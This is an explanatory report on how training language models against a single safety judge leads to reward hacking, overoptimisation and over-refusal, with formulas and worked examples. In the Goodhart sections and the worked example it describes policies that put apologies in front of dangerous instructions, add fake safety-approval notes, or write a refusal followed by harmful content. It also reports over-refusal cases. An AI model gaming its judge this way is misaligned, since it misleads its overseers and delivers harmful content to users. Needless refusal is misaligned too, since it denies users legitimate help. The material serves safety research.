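# Effects of optimising language models against a single LLM judge in safety training

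## Language-model judges, safety training and refusals

In safety training, developers teach a language model to refuse requests for harmful help while still answering others. The model writes by drawing each next fragment of text from a set of probabilities, which training adjusts. To adjust them correctly, developers need judgments on a very large number of answers. Human raters used to supply most of these, but increasingly a second model does, as Lee, Moon and colleagues note in *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026).

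The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries things and receives a numerical reward. The model that scores its answers is the judge. The developers' true objective is for the policy to withhold dangerous help and nothing else. Nobody can compute that directly, so training uses the judge's score, called the proxy score, and problems arise when it differs from the true objective.

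### Refusal training

Traditional safety training teaches a model either to comply fully with a request or to refuse it outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's earlier models learned to make this choice based on the user's apparent intent. In the simplest form of this training, developers fine-tune the model (train it further on example texts) on harmful requests paired with refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a side effect in which the model learns to associate refusal with any wording that tends to precede it in the examples, including harmless wording.

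The result is over-refusal, in which the model refuses requests it could answer safely. In the best-known case, in 2023, a user asked Meta's Llama 2 how to kill a Linux process, meaning to stop a program. The model declined to harm Linux processes "or any other living being". Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* attributes such failures more to an overly cautious period of development than to the training algorithm, and adds that the story faded quickly.

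Refusal training can also fail in the other direction. Yuan and colleagues show OpenAI's o3 model giving full technical details for setting off a pyrotechnic charge when the request read like an engineering problem, then refusing the same details when the wording sounded more suspicious. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead multiplied a safety score for the answer by a helpfulness score, so that a safe partial answer could earn a high reward. Under this approach, a plain refusal is still the right response to some requests.

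### One training step

Lee and colleagues' experiment follows the usual training loop. Each step draws 32 prompts from a pool in which 40% are harmful, and the policy writes eight answers to each. For a harmful prompt, the judge estimates the probability that the answer meaningfully helps someone cause harm. For any other prompt, it estimates the probability that the answer is a refusal. The reward in both cases is one minus the estimated probability. Over 300 steps, the judge scores 76,800 answers.

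In a simplified example with made-up scores, a judge might score a group of four answers to a harmful request for help forging a prescription. A flat refusal gets 0.98, a refusal that also explains how to see a doctor cheaply gets 0.95, a vague answer with a few usable hints gets 0.60, and full instructions get 0.07. Developers can use these scores in two ways.

Best-of-N selection keeps the top answer, here the flat refusal, and discards the rest. A developer can do this each time a user sends a request, which requires generating N answers and leaves the policy unchanged. Alternatively, the developer can collect the selected answers and fine-tune the policy on them.

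Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, uses all four. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation, the typical spread around that average. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the result as a measure of how much better an answer is than the others in its group. In the example, the average is 0.65 and the four results are about +0.90, +0.82, −0.14 and −1.58. The update then makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely.

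Because each answer's score is compared with the rest of its group, small differences can have a large effect. Suppose that, later in training, all four answers are decent refusals scoring 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99. The last one gets +1.41, a stronger push than the flat refusal got for beating a set of forging instructions. If the extra 0.01 reflects only the judge's bias towards a certain phrase, the policy moves towards that phrase. When all the scores are identical, the group provides no training signal. The Qwen Team at Alibaba sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt before a similar kind of training and dropped every prompt whose answers were all safe or all unsafe (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025).

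Over many training steps, the policy drifts away from the model it started as. The standard measure of this drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, one samples answers from the trained policy, takes the logarithm of how many times more probable each has become since the start of training, and averages the results. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Zero means no change, and one nat means the policy's answers have become about 2.7 times more probable on geometric average. Best-of-N sampling also shifts the distribution of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) put the divergence at roughly 6 nats for the best of 1,000 samples and roughly 10 for the best of 60,000.

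To keep the policy near its starting point, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from that point. Lee and colleagues used a very small penalty in their main runs, and Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used none by default because they saw no gain from it. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can move far in ways unrelated to the score, or change its behaviour substantially within a small distance, so equal KL under two training methods does not mean equal optimisation.

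### What a judge returns

The scalar reward model is the oldest kind of judge used in this work. Developers take a language model, replace its text output with a single number, and train it on pairs of answers to predict which one a person would prefer. The number has no natural zero and comes without an explanation.

A guard classifier is a model trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. WildGuard (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) separately labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response refuses. Qwen3Guard adds a middle label, "controversial", for content on which reasonable safety policies differ. A developer can turn the label into a reward of one or zero, or use the classifier's probability as a finer-grained reward. Jev, the commercial judge in Lee and colleagues' main experiments, returns only a probability, in answer to a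 fixed question that the developer sets.

The third option is to write instructions for a general-purpose model. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) had an OpenAI model answer yes or no to narrow statements about a response, such as that it contains a short apology, and used the probability of "yes" in the reward. They chose narrow statements because general principles like those in Constitutional AI leave the judge a lot of discretion over what counts as harmful. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to grade the severity of a refusal from 1 (a direct answer) to 5 (a shutdown that blocks even safe neighbouring requests). On harmless prompts, the training reward averages that grade with a scalar reward model's score.

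Some prompted or fine-tuned judges write out their reasoning before they score. Liu and colleagues' judges do this, then give a whole number from 0 to 9. Training uses the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, which separates answers that would otherwise tie. OpenAI's safe-completion method also uses a reasoning judge, prompted with the written safety policy, to remove unsafe examples from the fine-tuning data.

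### Missed harm and false rejection

A safety judge can make two kinds of error. The first is missed harm, where the judge passes a harmful answer as safe. For example, a user asks for a scam letter aimed at pensioners, and the judge passes an answer that opens with a paragraph condemning fraud and then supplies the letter "for awareness". The second is false rejection, where the judge marks down an acceptable answer. For example, a user asks how to kill a Python process, and the judge flags the correct command as violent.

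Training on these mistakes reinforces the scam letter as much as a genuine refusal. It also discourages the correct command and reinforces a needless refusal in the same group instead. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) includes a real example, in which the judge compared four attempts at a benign request in pairs. The best attempt, which used the available files, earned 2.5 points. A refusal came second with 2.0, ahead of two attempts that ignored the files. The refusal scored above the group average of 1.5, so GRPO would reinforce it, even though the judge was instructed to prefer helpful completion in borderline cases.

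A reward based only on harm labels does not penalise needless refusals, however accurate the labels are. Rao and colleagues observe that a correct reply about the Python process and an over-refusal are both harmless, so both get the same label. The Qwen Team anticipated that a policy rewarded only for safety might learn to refuse everything, and tested a second reward that penalised refusals.

Counting either kind of error requires knowing the right verdict, and people disagree about what that is. Three annotators labelled each item in WildGuard's test set. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they reached 0.72 on whether a response was a refusal but only 0.50 on whether it was harmful. Public test sets also differ in strictness. The Qwen Team found that WildGuard fits one of them well but is far too restrictive by the standards of another. Some apparent judge errors are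 therefore differences in policy, and an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing which policy it was measured against.

### Why developers use one judge

Developers use language-model judges partly because they can cost much less than human raters. Mu and colleagues describe human safety labels as slow and expensive to collect, and liable to go out of date whenever the guidelines change. Human raters also make mistakes. In one of their experiments, some raters preferred answers to people at risk of self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which is no use in other countries. Lee and colleagues paid 14 cents to have the automated judge Jev rescore 4,324 items. At that rate, scoring all the answers in one of their training runs would cost about $2.50.

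The judge's speed matters because the policy cannot update until the scores arrive. Scoring with a judge that reasons can take at least as much computing as training the policy. Liu and colleagues used 32 graphics processors to train the policy and another 32 to run the judge, for about 120 hours. A second such judge would add a similar amount of computing.

Safety training also lacks an answer key. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it can't check whether a refusal was warranted or whether a chemistry answer gave too much detail, so a person or a model has to judge. Developers who have a judge that agrees well with human labels may see little need for a second. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that training on a model's feedback passes on that model's blind spots and biases. With a single judge, the training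 loop has no other score to help correct them.

### Reward hacking, overoptimisation and Goodhart's law

Reward hacking is when a policy exploits a flaw in the judge to raise its score without doing what the developers wanted. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a crude example from school mathematics. A small language model was given the correct answers and graded solutions from 1 to 5. The scores it gave rose sharply while the policy's actual accuracy peaked early, and the policy filled its solutions with unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags.

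Formal definitions differ on what counts as reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines it as optimisation of an imperfect proxy that leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a firmer threshold, requiring the policy to end up worse on the true reward than the one it started from. By that standard, a policy that first improves on the true reward and then loses half the improvement does not count as reward hacking.

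Overoptimisation is the broader term and means that further optimisation raises the proxy score while the true objective stalls or falls, whatever the cause. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An overoptimised policy gets higher scores from the judge on new prompts as well as old, so the usual safeguard of holding back some test prompts will not expose the problem if the same judge scores them.

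Both ideas descend from Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, whose popular version runs "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split it into four mechanisms, which often occur together:

- Regressional. The proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest proxy also chooses favourable noise. The top-scoring refusal out of 64 is probably a good one, but it probably also contains a phrase that the judge happens to overrate.
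- Extremal. Strong selection reaches cases unlike those in which proxy and goal went together. A judge that learned from ordinary refusals and ordinary harmful answers meets replies written half in prose and half in computer code, and its scores for them bear no relation to harm.
- Causal. The proxy and the goal go together without the one producing the other, so acting on the proxy leaves the goal where it was. Safe answers in the judge's training data often begin with an apology, and the policy learns to put an apology in front of dangerous instructions.
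- Adversarial. Another agent, with goals of its own, works on the measure. The policy adds a made-up note saying that a safety team has approved the answer, and the judge believes it.

The last category fits only loosely, because Manheim and Garrabrant had in mind people who respond to incentives, like the breeders in the (possibly invented) story of colonial India who raised cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A policy under training may reach the same result without having anything like a goal, simply because answers with the note scored higher.

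The distinction is still useful for interpreting results because the mechanisms produce different patterns. Gao and colleagues show that, under simple assumptions about the noise, regressional Goodhart alone makes the true score rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. A true score that rises and then falls therefore suggests one of the other mechanisms, or noise that violates those assumptions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional form as the easiest to overcome, because one can correct for it statistically, and the extremal form as harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes abruptly as optimisation gets stronger.

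### What the evidence has to settle

It remains to find out which of these possible effects actually occur when a single judge trains a policy to refuse, and how large they are. Much of the careful measurement comes from training for general helpfulness or mathematics, and the results may not carry over to safety training. There, a policy can always get a high score on a harmful prompt by giving a short refusal, an easy option that has no counterpart in mathematics. This might make elaborate tricks unnecessary and over-refusal the main danger. Refusals are also harder to measure. Experimenters can check a mathematical answer against the correct one, but to assess refusals they have to rely on a second judge, which may make the same mistakes as the first, or on people, who agree only moderately about what is harmful.

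## Mathematical results: how selecting by score changes a model's answers

Selecting answers by score and reinforcing them by score both make high-scoring answers more common. In an idealised version of each method, an exact formula gives the final mix of answers using only the policy's starting probabilities and the judge's scores. These formulas make it possible to calculate how a particular mistake by the judge would change a policy.

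### The mix of answers after best-of-N selection

Take a single prompt. Let p(y) be the probability of answer y under the starting policy, and let F(y) be the share of the policy's answers that score no higher than y. Best-of-N returns y if one of the N draws is y and the other N − 1 all score lower. Any of the N draws can be the winner, and the others all score lower with probability F(y)^(N−1). The new distribution, q, is therefore

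q(y) = N × p(y) × F(y)^(N−1)

Selecting the highest-scoring of N = 16 answers makes an answer with a median score about 2,000 times rarer and an answer with the top score almost 16 times as common. No answer can become more than N times as common. Only the ranking matters, so two judges that rank the same answer first will select it even if one scores it 0.99 and the other 0.51.

The KL divergence is the average of ln(q(y)/p(y)) over the selected answers, which equals ln N plus (N − 1) times the average of ln F(y). If scores never tie, F(y) for a random draw is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The selected answer has the largest of N such values, and the logarithm of that largest value averages −1/N. The divergence is therefore ln N − (N − 1)/N, the formula Gao and colleagues used for their best-of-N figures.

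Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this expression is only an upper bound, although researchers long treated it as always exact. It is exact when no two draws can tie, but draws can tie whenever the same answer can come up twice, even if every distinct answer has its own score. In their simplest example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the expression grows without limit as the number of draws increases.

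The gap is likely to matter for refusals, because a model may repeat the same stock sentence word for word. If the top-scoring answer is a stock refusal that the model gives 30% of the time before selection, the divergence cannot exceed ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2 nats, however large N is.

Beirami and colleagues also show that a best-of-N answer gets a higher judge score than a single new sample from the same model at most N/(N+1) of the time, which is 80% at N = 4 and 98% at N = 64. Most of the possible improvement comes at small N, but rare top-scoring answers keep becoming more common as N grows well beyond that.

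### The target of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims for the highest value of the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The coefficient β sets the price of drift. The best possible policy is

q(y) = p(y) × exp(s(y)/β) / Z

where s(y) is the score and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take logarithms of this formula and solve for the score, which gives s(y) = β × (ln q(y) − ln p(y) + ln Z). Substituting that into the objective for any policy π, and cancelling terms, leaves

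β × ln Z − β × KL(π from q)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals q, so q is the only optimum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof for any finite Z. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves the same for a finite set of answers, where Z is always finite, and also shows that any other policy falls short of the optimum by exactly β times its divergence from q.

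This formula multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(score gap/β). A gap of 0.05 multiplies the odds by 1.6 when β is 0.1, and by 148 when β is 0.01. The size of the gap matters, unlike in best-of-N, and there is no fixed cap on how much an answer can gain.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. On a harmful prompt, the starting policy refuses cleanly 60% of the time, and the judge scores these answers 0.90. It plainly complies 38% of the time, and the judge scores these 0.10. In the remaining 2%, it writes a refusal and then supplies the harmful content. The judge gives these hybrid answers 0.95 because it scores the longer refusal highly and does not detect the harmful content after it.

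Best-of-N returns plain compliance only if all N draws are plain compliance, which has probability 0.38^N. It returns the hybrid if at least one draw is a hybrid, which has probability 1 − 0.98^N. The shares after reinforcement learning are the starting shares multiplied by exp(score/β) and rescaled to sum to 1.

| Method | Clean refusal | Hybrid | Plain compliance | Harmful in total | Mean score | KL (nats) |
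|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy (N = 1) | 60.0% | 2.0% | 38.0% | 40.0% | 0.597 | 0 |
| Best of 4 | 90.2% | 7.8% | 2.1% | 9.8% | 0.887 | 0.41 |
| Best of 16 | 72.4% | 27.6% | 0.0% | 27.6% | 0.914 | 0.86 |
| Best of 64 | 27.4% | 72.6% | 0.0% | 72.6% | 0.936 | 2.39 |
| RL, β = 0.5 | 85.9% | 3.2% | 11.0% | 14.1% | 0.814 | 0.19 |
| RL, β = 0.1 | 94.8% | 5.2% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 0.902 | 0.48 |
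| RL, β = 0.02 | 71.1% | 28.9% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 0.914 | 0.89 |
| RL, β = 0.01 | 16.8% | 83.2% | 0.0% | 83.2% | 0.942 | 2.89 |

Light optimisation greatly reduces the harmful share of answers, because most harmful answers were plain compliance, which the judge correctly scores low. Once plain compliance is gone, further optimisation can only shift answers between clean refusals and hybrids, and the judge wrongly scores hybrids higher. In this example, the best choice of N is 4. Under reinforcement learning, the harmful share reaches a minimum of about 4.7% near β = 0.15. The mean score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress from N = 4 to N = 64 while the harmful share rose from 9.8% to 72.6%.

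The size of the judge's mistake affects reinforcement learning, but it affects best of 64 only if it changes the ranking of answers. If the hybrid scored 0.901 instead of 0.95, the ranking would stay the same, so best of 64 would still return harmful content 72.6% of the time. Reinforcement learning at β = 0.01 would do so only 3.6% of the time.

The KL penalty does little to prevent the shift to hybrids because the starting policy already produces them. *ARMOR* (2026) describes how, in general, the penalty discourages answers that were unlikely at the start but not the loss of good ones, so a policy can, with little penalty, collapse onto a few "shortcut" answers that the original model already gave. Here, switching completely to hybrids gives a KL divergence of ln 50, or 3.9 nats. At β = 0.01, this reduces the reward by 0.039, less than the extra 0.05 that the judge gives a hybrid.

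### Pass/fail scores

Now suppose the developer gives a reward of one to any answer that scores above 0.5 and zero to the rest. Clean refusals and hybrids both get a reward of one, so both formulas multiply their shares by the same factor, and the ratio between them stays at 60 to 2. For best-of-N, this assumes that it picks at random among passing answers. As optimisation gets stronger, the share of plain compliance falls towards zero and the harmful share approaches 2/62, or 3.2%. The KL divergence cannot rise above ln(1/0.62), or 0.48 nats.

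A pass/fail score stops the judge's mistake from growing but does not correct it. The final share of harmful answers equals their initial share among the answers that pass. If the policy had begun with 40% clean refusals and 20% hybrids, the harmful share would settle at one third. The developer also can't reward a helpful refusal more than a curt one.

The result also relies on the KL penalty. Without it, every mixture of passing answers earns the same reward, including one made up entirely of hybrids, so the final policy depends on the course of training. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself pushes a policy towards a few outcomes, and that the KL penalty merely opposes this pressure. Collapse would more likely favour the clean refusals, which start out 30 times as common, but the reward does not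 ensure this.

### How actual training runs depart from the target

A run can only reinforce answers that the policy generates. The 2% hybrid would appear in about 15% of groups of eight, often enough for training to reinforce it. An answer with a starting probability of one in a million would probably never appear among the 76,800 answers in one of Lee and colleagues' runs, even if the formula gave it most of the final probability. Without the penalty, the target puts all the probability on the top-scoring answers, and in practice the length of the run limits the drift.

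When there is a penalty, common software often applies it incorrectly. Nobody can compute the KL divergence over all possible texts, so training relies on estimates from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines two standard estimates, each of which a developer can put either into the reward or directly into the loss, the quantity that training minimises. All four combinations estimate the divergence correctly on average, but only one pushes the policy in the right direction on average. GRPO usually uses one of the other three, so it does not optimise the objective that developers write down. In the paper's runs on mathematics problems, GRPO's version still trained stably. Another combination, which on average does not push the policy in any direction, made some runs unstable, and a third combination led to collapse.

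*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) shows that training with one common estimate of the KL gradient makes the final probability of an answer proportional to p(y)/(λ − s(y)), where λ is a constant slightly above the highest score. In the worked example with β = 0.1, the harmful share is then about 14%, compared with 5.2% under the intended formula.

GRPO complicates this by dividing by the group's standard deviation. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that the policies GRPO settles on do not have the exponential form. As a policy concentrates on one answer, the standard deviation shrinks, and so does the penalty's effective weight. The example's percentages for reinforcement learning therefore indicate the direction of the effect but do not predict the results of any particular run.

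### When the judge's errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether a KL penalty can guarantee a good outcome when the judge makes errors. It models the proxy score as an answer's true value plus an error. The outcome depends largely on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is light-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls at least as fast as some exponential in x, as with a normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if that probability falls more slowly than any exponential.

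If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy. Suppose the error exceeds 1,000 in one answer out of a million. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time gains at least 10 points of average score for a divergence of only 0.08 nats. If errors above 1,000,000 occur once in a trillion answers, a policy can gain the same 10 points by giving those once in 100,000 answers, for 0.00015 nats. With a light tail such as exp(−x), making an error of 1,000 appear 1% of the time would cost about 10 nats. (These figures are illustrations too.)

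If the true value is light-tailed, a policy that has diverged little from the original model cannot have improved much on it. The score can then rise without limit while the answers remain, on average, no better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". They show only that such policies exist. Whether training produces one depends on how the run goes, and they think the score and the divergence are more likely to both grow.

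They also prove that when errors are light-tailed, the optimal policy's true value rises without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that true value has no upper bound and is independent of the error.

To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models. On 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model, the scores of the larger one, Starling 7B, looked roughly normal and therefore light-tailed. The results on random strings of text were ambiguous. A search for strings with extreme scores found only very improbable ones. Giving the best of them as an answer 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats for a gain of less than 0.03. The evidence covers only two fairly small models, and the search tested a tiny fraction of possible texts.

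The theorem does not apply to many safety judges, because their score is a probability between 0 and 1, which has no tail. But selecting by a bounded score can still favour harmful answers. In the worked example, scores never exceed 0.95, yet the harmful share reaches 83.2%. This happens because the judge's error is not independent of the true value, and its large positive error falls on exactly the answers that are harmful. Kwa and colleagues expect real errors to violate independence as well, and suggest this as the reason Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall.

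It is hard to replace this assumption with a weaker one. In one counterexample, the judge's error averages zero at every level of quality but varies only among mediocre answers, while very good and very bad answers are scored without error. Selecting for extreme scores then returns mediocre answers, because only they can receive a large positive error.

### When best-of-N is the best way to use a judge

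Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the judge's error differently, by ε, the root-mean-square gap between its score and the true reward on the starting policy's answers. They then bound the shortfall in true reward compared with some better policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound for best-of-N is

C/N + √N × ε

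C, the coverage, is how many times more often the better policy gives its answers than the starting policy does, on average. The first term falls as N grows because more draws make it more likely that at least one answer is good. The second term grows with N because best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely as before. The average squared error on the selected answers is therefore at most N times what it was before selection, and the typical error is at most √N times what it was.

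Balancing the two terms leaves a shortfall that scales with ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N cannot do better in general, although the lower limit on the shortfall for any method scales with ε. For an error of 0.01, ignoring constants, these shortfalls are 0.046 and 0.01. Best-of-N's shortfall also scales with ε if C bounds the ratio for every answer as well as the average ratio.

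Refusals may often meet this condition, at least in a model that already refuses fairly frequently. In the worked example, a policy that always refuses cleanly gives each of its answers only 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as often as the starting policy does. If a clean refusal is worth 1 and harmful content 0, the judge's root-mean-square error is 0.17. The recommended N under the theorem is then about 3, up to an unspecified constant, and the actual best value is 4. A developer who did not know the true rewards could not do this calculation, and Huang and colleagues note that the point at which more samples start to make results worse may be impossible to know, especially for individual prompts.

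One proposed alternative replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which penalises large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. An answer's probability then grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, instead of exponentially. For a fixed penalty, drawing more samples cannot push the true reward below a guaranteed level. With a coefficient of 0.01, the chi-squared penalty would give 12.9% harmful answers in the worked example, compared with 83.2% under the KL penalty. However, the two penalties' coefficients are not directly comparable, and at 0.001 or below the chi-squared penalty also produces only hybrids.

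In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that the criticism of best-of-N comes mostly from how error is measured. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not which answer wins, so they instead count how often the judge ranks a random pair of answers wrongly. They judge success by how often the selected answer beats one from the starting policy. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal. They add that Huang and colleagues, whose paper Block co-authored, had already recognised this optimality for rewards that are simply right or wrong, and that a tuned best-of-N mostly outperformed the chi-squared method in practice. For a refusal judge, this makes choosing N more important than choosing the method. According to both papers, too large an N leads to reward hacking.

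### Why an accurate judge can be a slow teacher

A judge that ranks every pair of answers correctly is the best possible judge for best-of-N, because it always picks the best of the N candidates. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* and show that such a judge is not necessarily the best for reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose the judge in the worked example ranked everything correctly but gave clean refusals 0.502, hybrids 0.501 and plain compliance 0.500. Best of 4 would cut the harmful share from 40% to 2.6%, but the reinforcement learning target at β = 0.1 would cut it only to 39.5%.

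Razin and colleagues proved a lower bound on how long training takes to raise the true reward by a given amount. The bound is proportional to the variance of the judge's scores on the starting policy's answers, raised to the power −1/3, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to language models in general, but it assumes exact gradients and infinitely small training steps.

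A further result applies to a much simpler policy, with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. There, training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate judge and fast with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate judge only has to score one good answer far above all the others. A third theorem shows that the better of two judges can depend on the policy, since a judge may give clearly different scores to the answers one policy tends to produce and nearly equal scores to those of another.

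An experiment tested this by training a model with 2.8 billion parameters on general instructions, using a strong reward model's scores as the true reward. One judge ranked all answers correctly but gave them scores that were close together. Training against it raised the true reward much more slowly than training against judges that ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the model's own answers correctly. After one pass through the data, the true improvement correlated at 0.83 with the variance of a judge's scores and at −0.28 with its accuracy on the model's own answers, though the experiment compared only a handful of judges. The advantage of the less accurate judges was temporary, because with longer training the true reward levelled off sooner under them and could fall.

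GRPO's division by the standard deviation widens small gaps between scores, but it may not solve the problem. Razin and colleagues warn that enlarging scores can also enlarge the noise in the estimates, and in preliminary experiments simple rescaling did not change the trends they observed.

### The errors of a real judge

All of these theorems start from assumptions about the judge's errors, such as the tail of their distribution, their average squared size or the rate of wrongly ranked pairs. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) bounds the possible gain by the amount of preference data, but it also assumes how the errors depend on that data. The theorems do not identify which answers a particular safety judge overrates.

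A judge's overall error rate does not show how often selection will return harmful content. The judge in the worked example agrees with the true ranking on 96.8% of random pairs of answers, where a pair counts as half an agreement if only one of the two rankings has a tie. A hypothetical second judge makes false rejections instead. The policy gives clean refusals 62% of the time and plain compliance 38% of the time, and this judge wrongly scores some of the refusals, making up 2% of all answers, below compliance. Its agreement is about the same, at 97.3%, but best of 16 almost never returns harmful content under this judge, compared with 27.6% of the time under the original.

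*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) examines the same problem in real reward models, using 32 sampled answers to each of several hundred questions with known solutions. It tests 14 scoring methods, one of them based only on length, on five benchmarks. For nearly all of the 70 combinations of method and benchmark, the agreement statistics could not rule out that the top-scored answer would be wrong every time. In 30 of them, picking the top-scored answer did worse than always taking the sample at one fixed position, such as the seventh, with the position chosen in hindsight. Pairwise accuracy was still useful for comparing judges, with a typical rank correlation of 0.86 with how well their selections performed. But a developer has to optimise against a judge, and check the results with something other than that judge, to find out which of its highest-scored answers are harmful.

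## Experiments where a stronger model stands in for human judgement

Human ratings are the obvious independent check on a judge, but it takes a very large number of them to detect small changes at many points in training. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human raters with a larger reward model, and several later studies copied this design.

### The design

An experiment of this kind has four steps:

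1. A gold judge, standing in for human raters, scores or compares a large set of answers.
2. The experimenters train a weaker judge on those labels, as a developer would train one on human labels.
3. They optimise a policy against the weaker judge, by best-of-N selection or by reinforcement learning.
4. At intervals, the gold judge scores the policy's answers. The policy gets no reward from these scores.

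The weaker judge supplies the proxy score and the gold judge supplies a substitute for the true objective.

The gold judge is usually much larger than the judge trained on its labels. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which used this design to test groups of reward models, explains that the size difference imitates the real difficulty that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture fully.

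The design does not account for errors in the labels, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. A human rater or a gold judge may choose an answer that only appears to be what was wanted. When the gold judge makes this mistake, the experiment counts a bad answer as good.

### Gold scores that rise and then fall

Gao and colleagues used versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 that had learned to follow instructions from human demonstrations. Their main policy had 1.2 billion parameters and the gold judge had 6 billion. The gold judge compared 100,000 pairs of the policy's answers, preferring whichever answer in each pair it scored higher. They trained weaker judges of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They set the starting policy's average score to zero and measured gold scores in standard deviations.

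As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. Two short formulas fitted the gold scores well. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

Best-of-N: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the judge. A larger α means a faster early gain, and a larger β means the gain runs out sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it also fit new data up to N = 60,000. They warn that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite.

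For a hypothetical judge with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the best-of-N gold score peaks at 0.8 when N is about 150. It is still 0.75 at N = 1,400 and falls to 0.6 at N = 22,000. The peak is similarly broad for any values of the constants. Stopping at half the peak's KL divergence gives 91% of the maximum gain under best-of-N and 95% under reinforcement learning. Going to twice the peak's divergence loses 17% of the maximum gain under best-of-N and 8% under reinforcement learning. Stopping too early therefore sacrifices fairly little of the gain, which is useful to a developer who has no gold judge and can't locate the peak.

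These curves are averages over many questions, and the results for single questions are much less orderly. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 answers, a judge with 12 million parameters chose "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it chose a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it chose an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, the highest of all.

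Gao and colleagues connected the two constants to forms of Goodhart's law. The proxy score grew roughly in proportion to d, so they interpreted the difference between its slope and α as regressional Goodhart, the loss from selecting for noise. They attributed the β term, and therefore the eventual fall, mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy's answers move away from those the judge was trained on. They did not expect their experiments to capture adversarial Goodhart, because they considered the models too weak to manipulate a judge, and they warned that the formulas might no longer hold once models could.

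### Judge size, training data and policy size

Optimising against larger judges produced higher gold scores, which then fell more slowly. For best-of-N, both constants, α and β, changed smoothly with the logarithm of the judge's size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size, and only β changed. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the peak gold score for a judge from its number of parameters.

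More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, judges of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. There was also weak evidence that judges with equal error on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and amount of training data.

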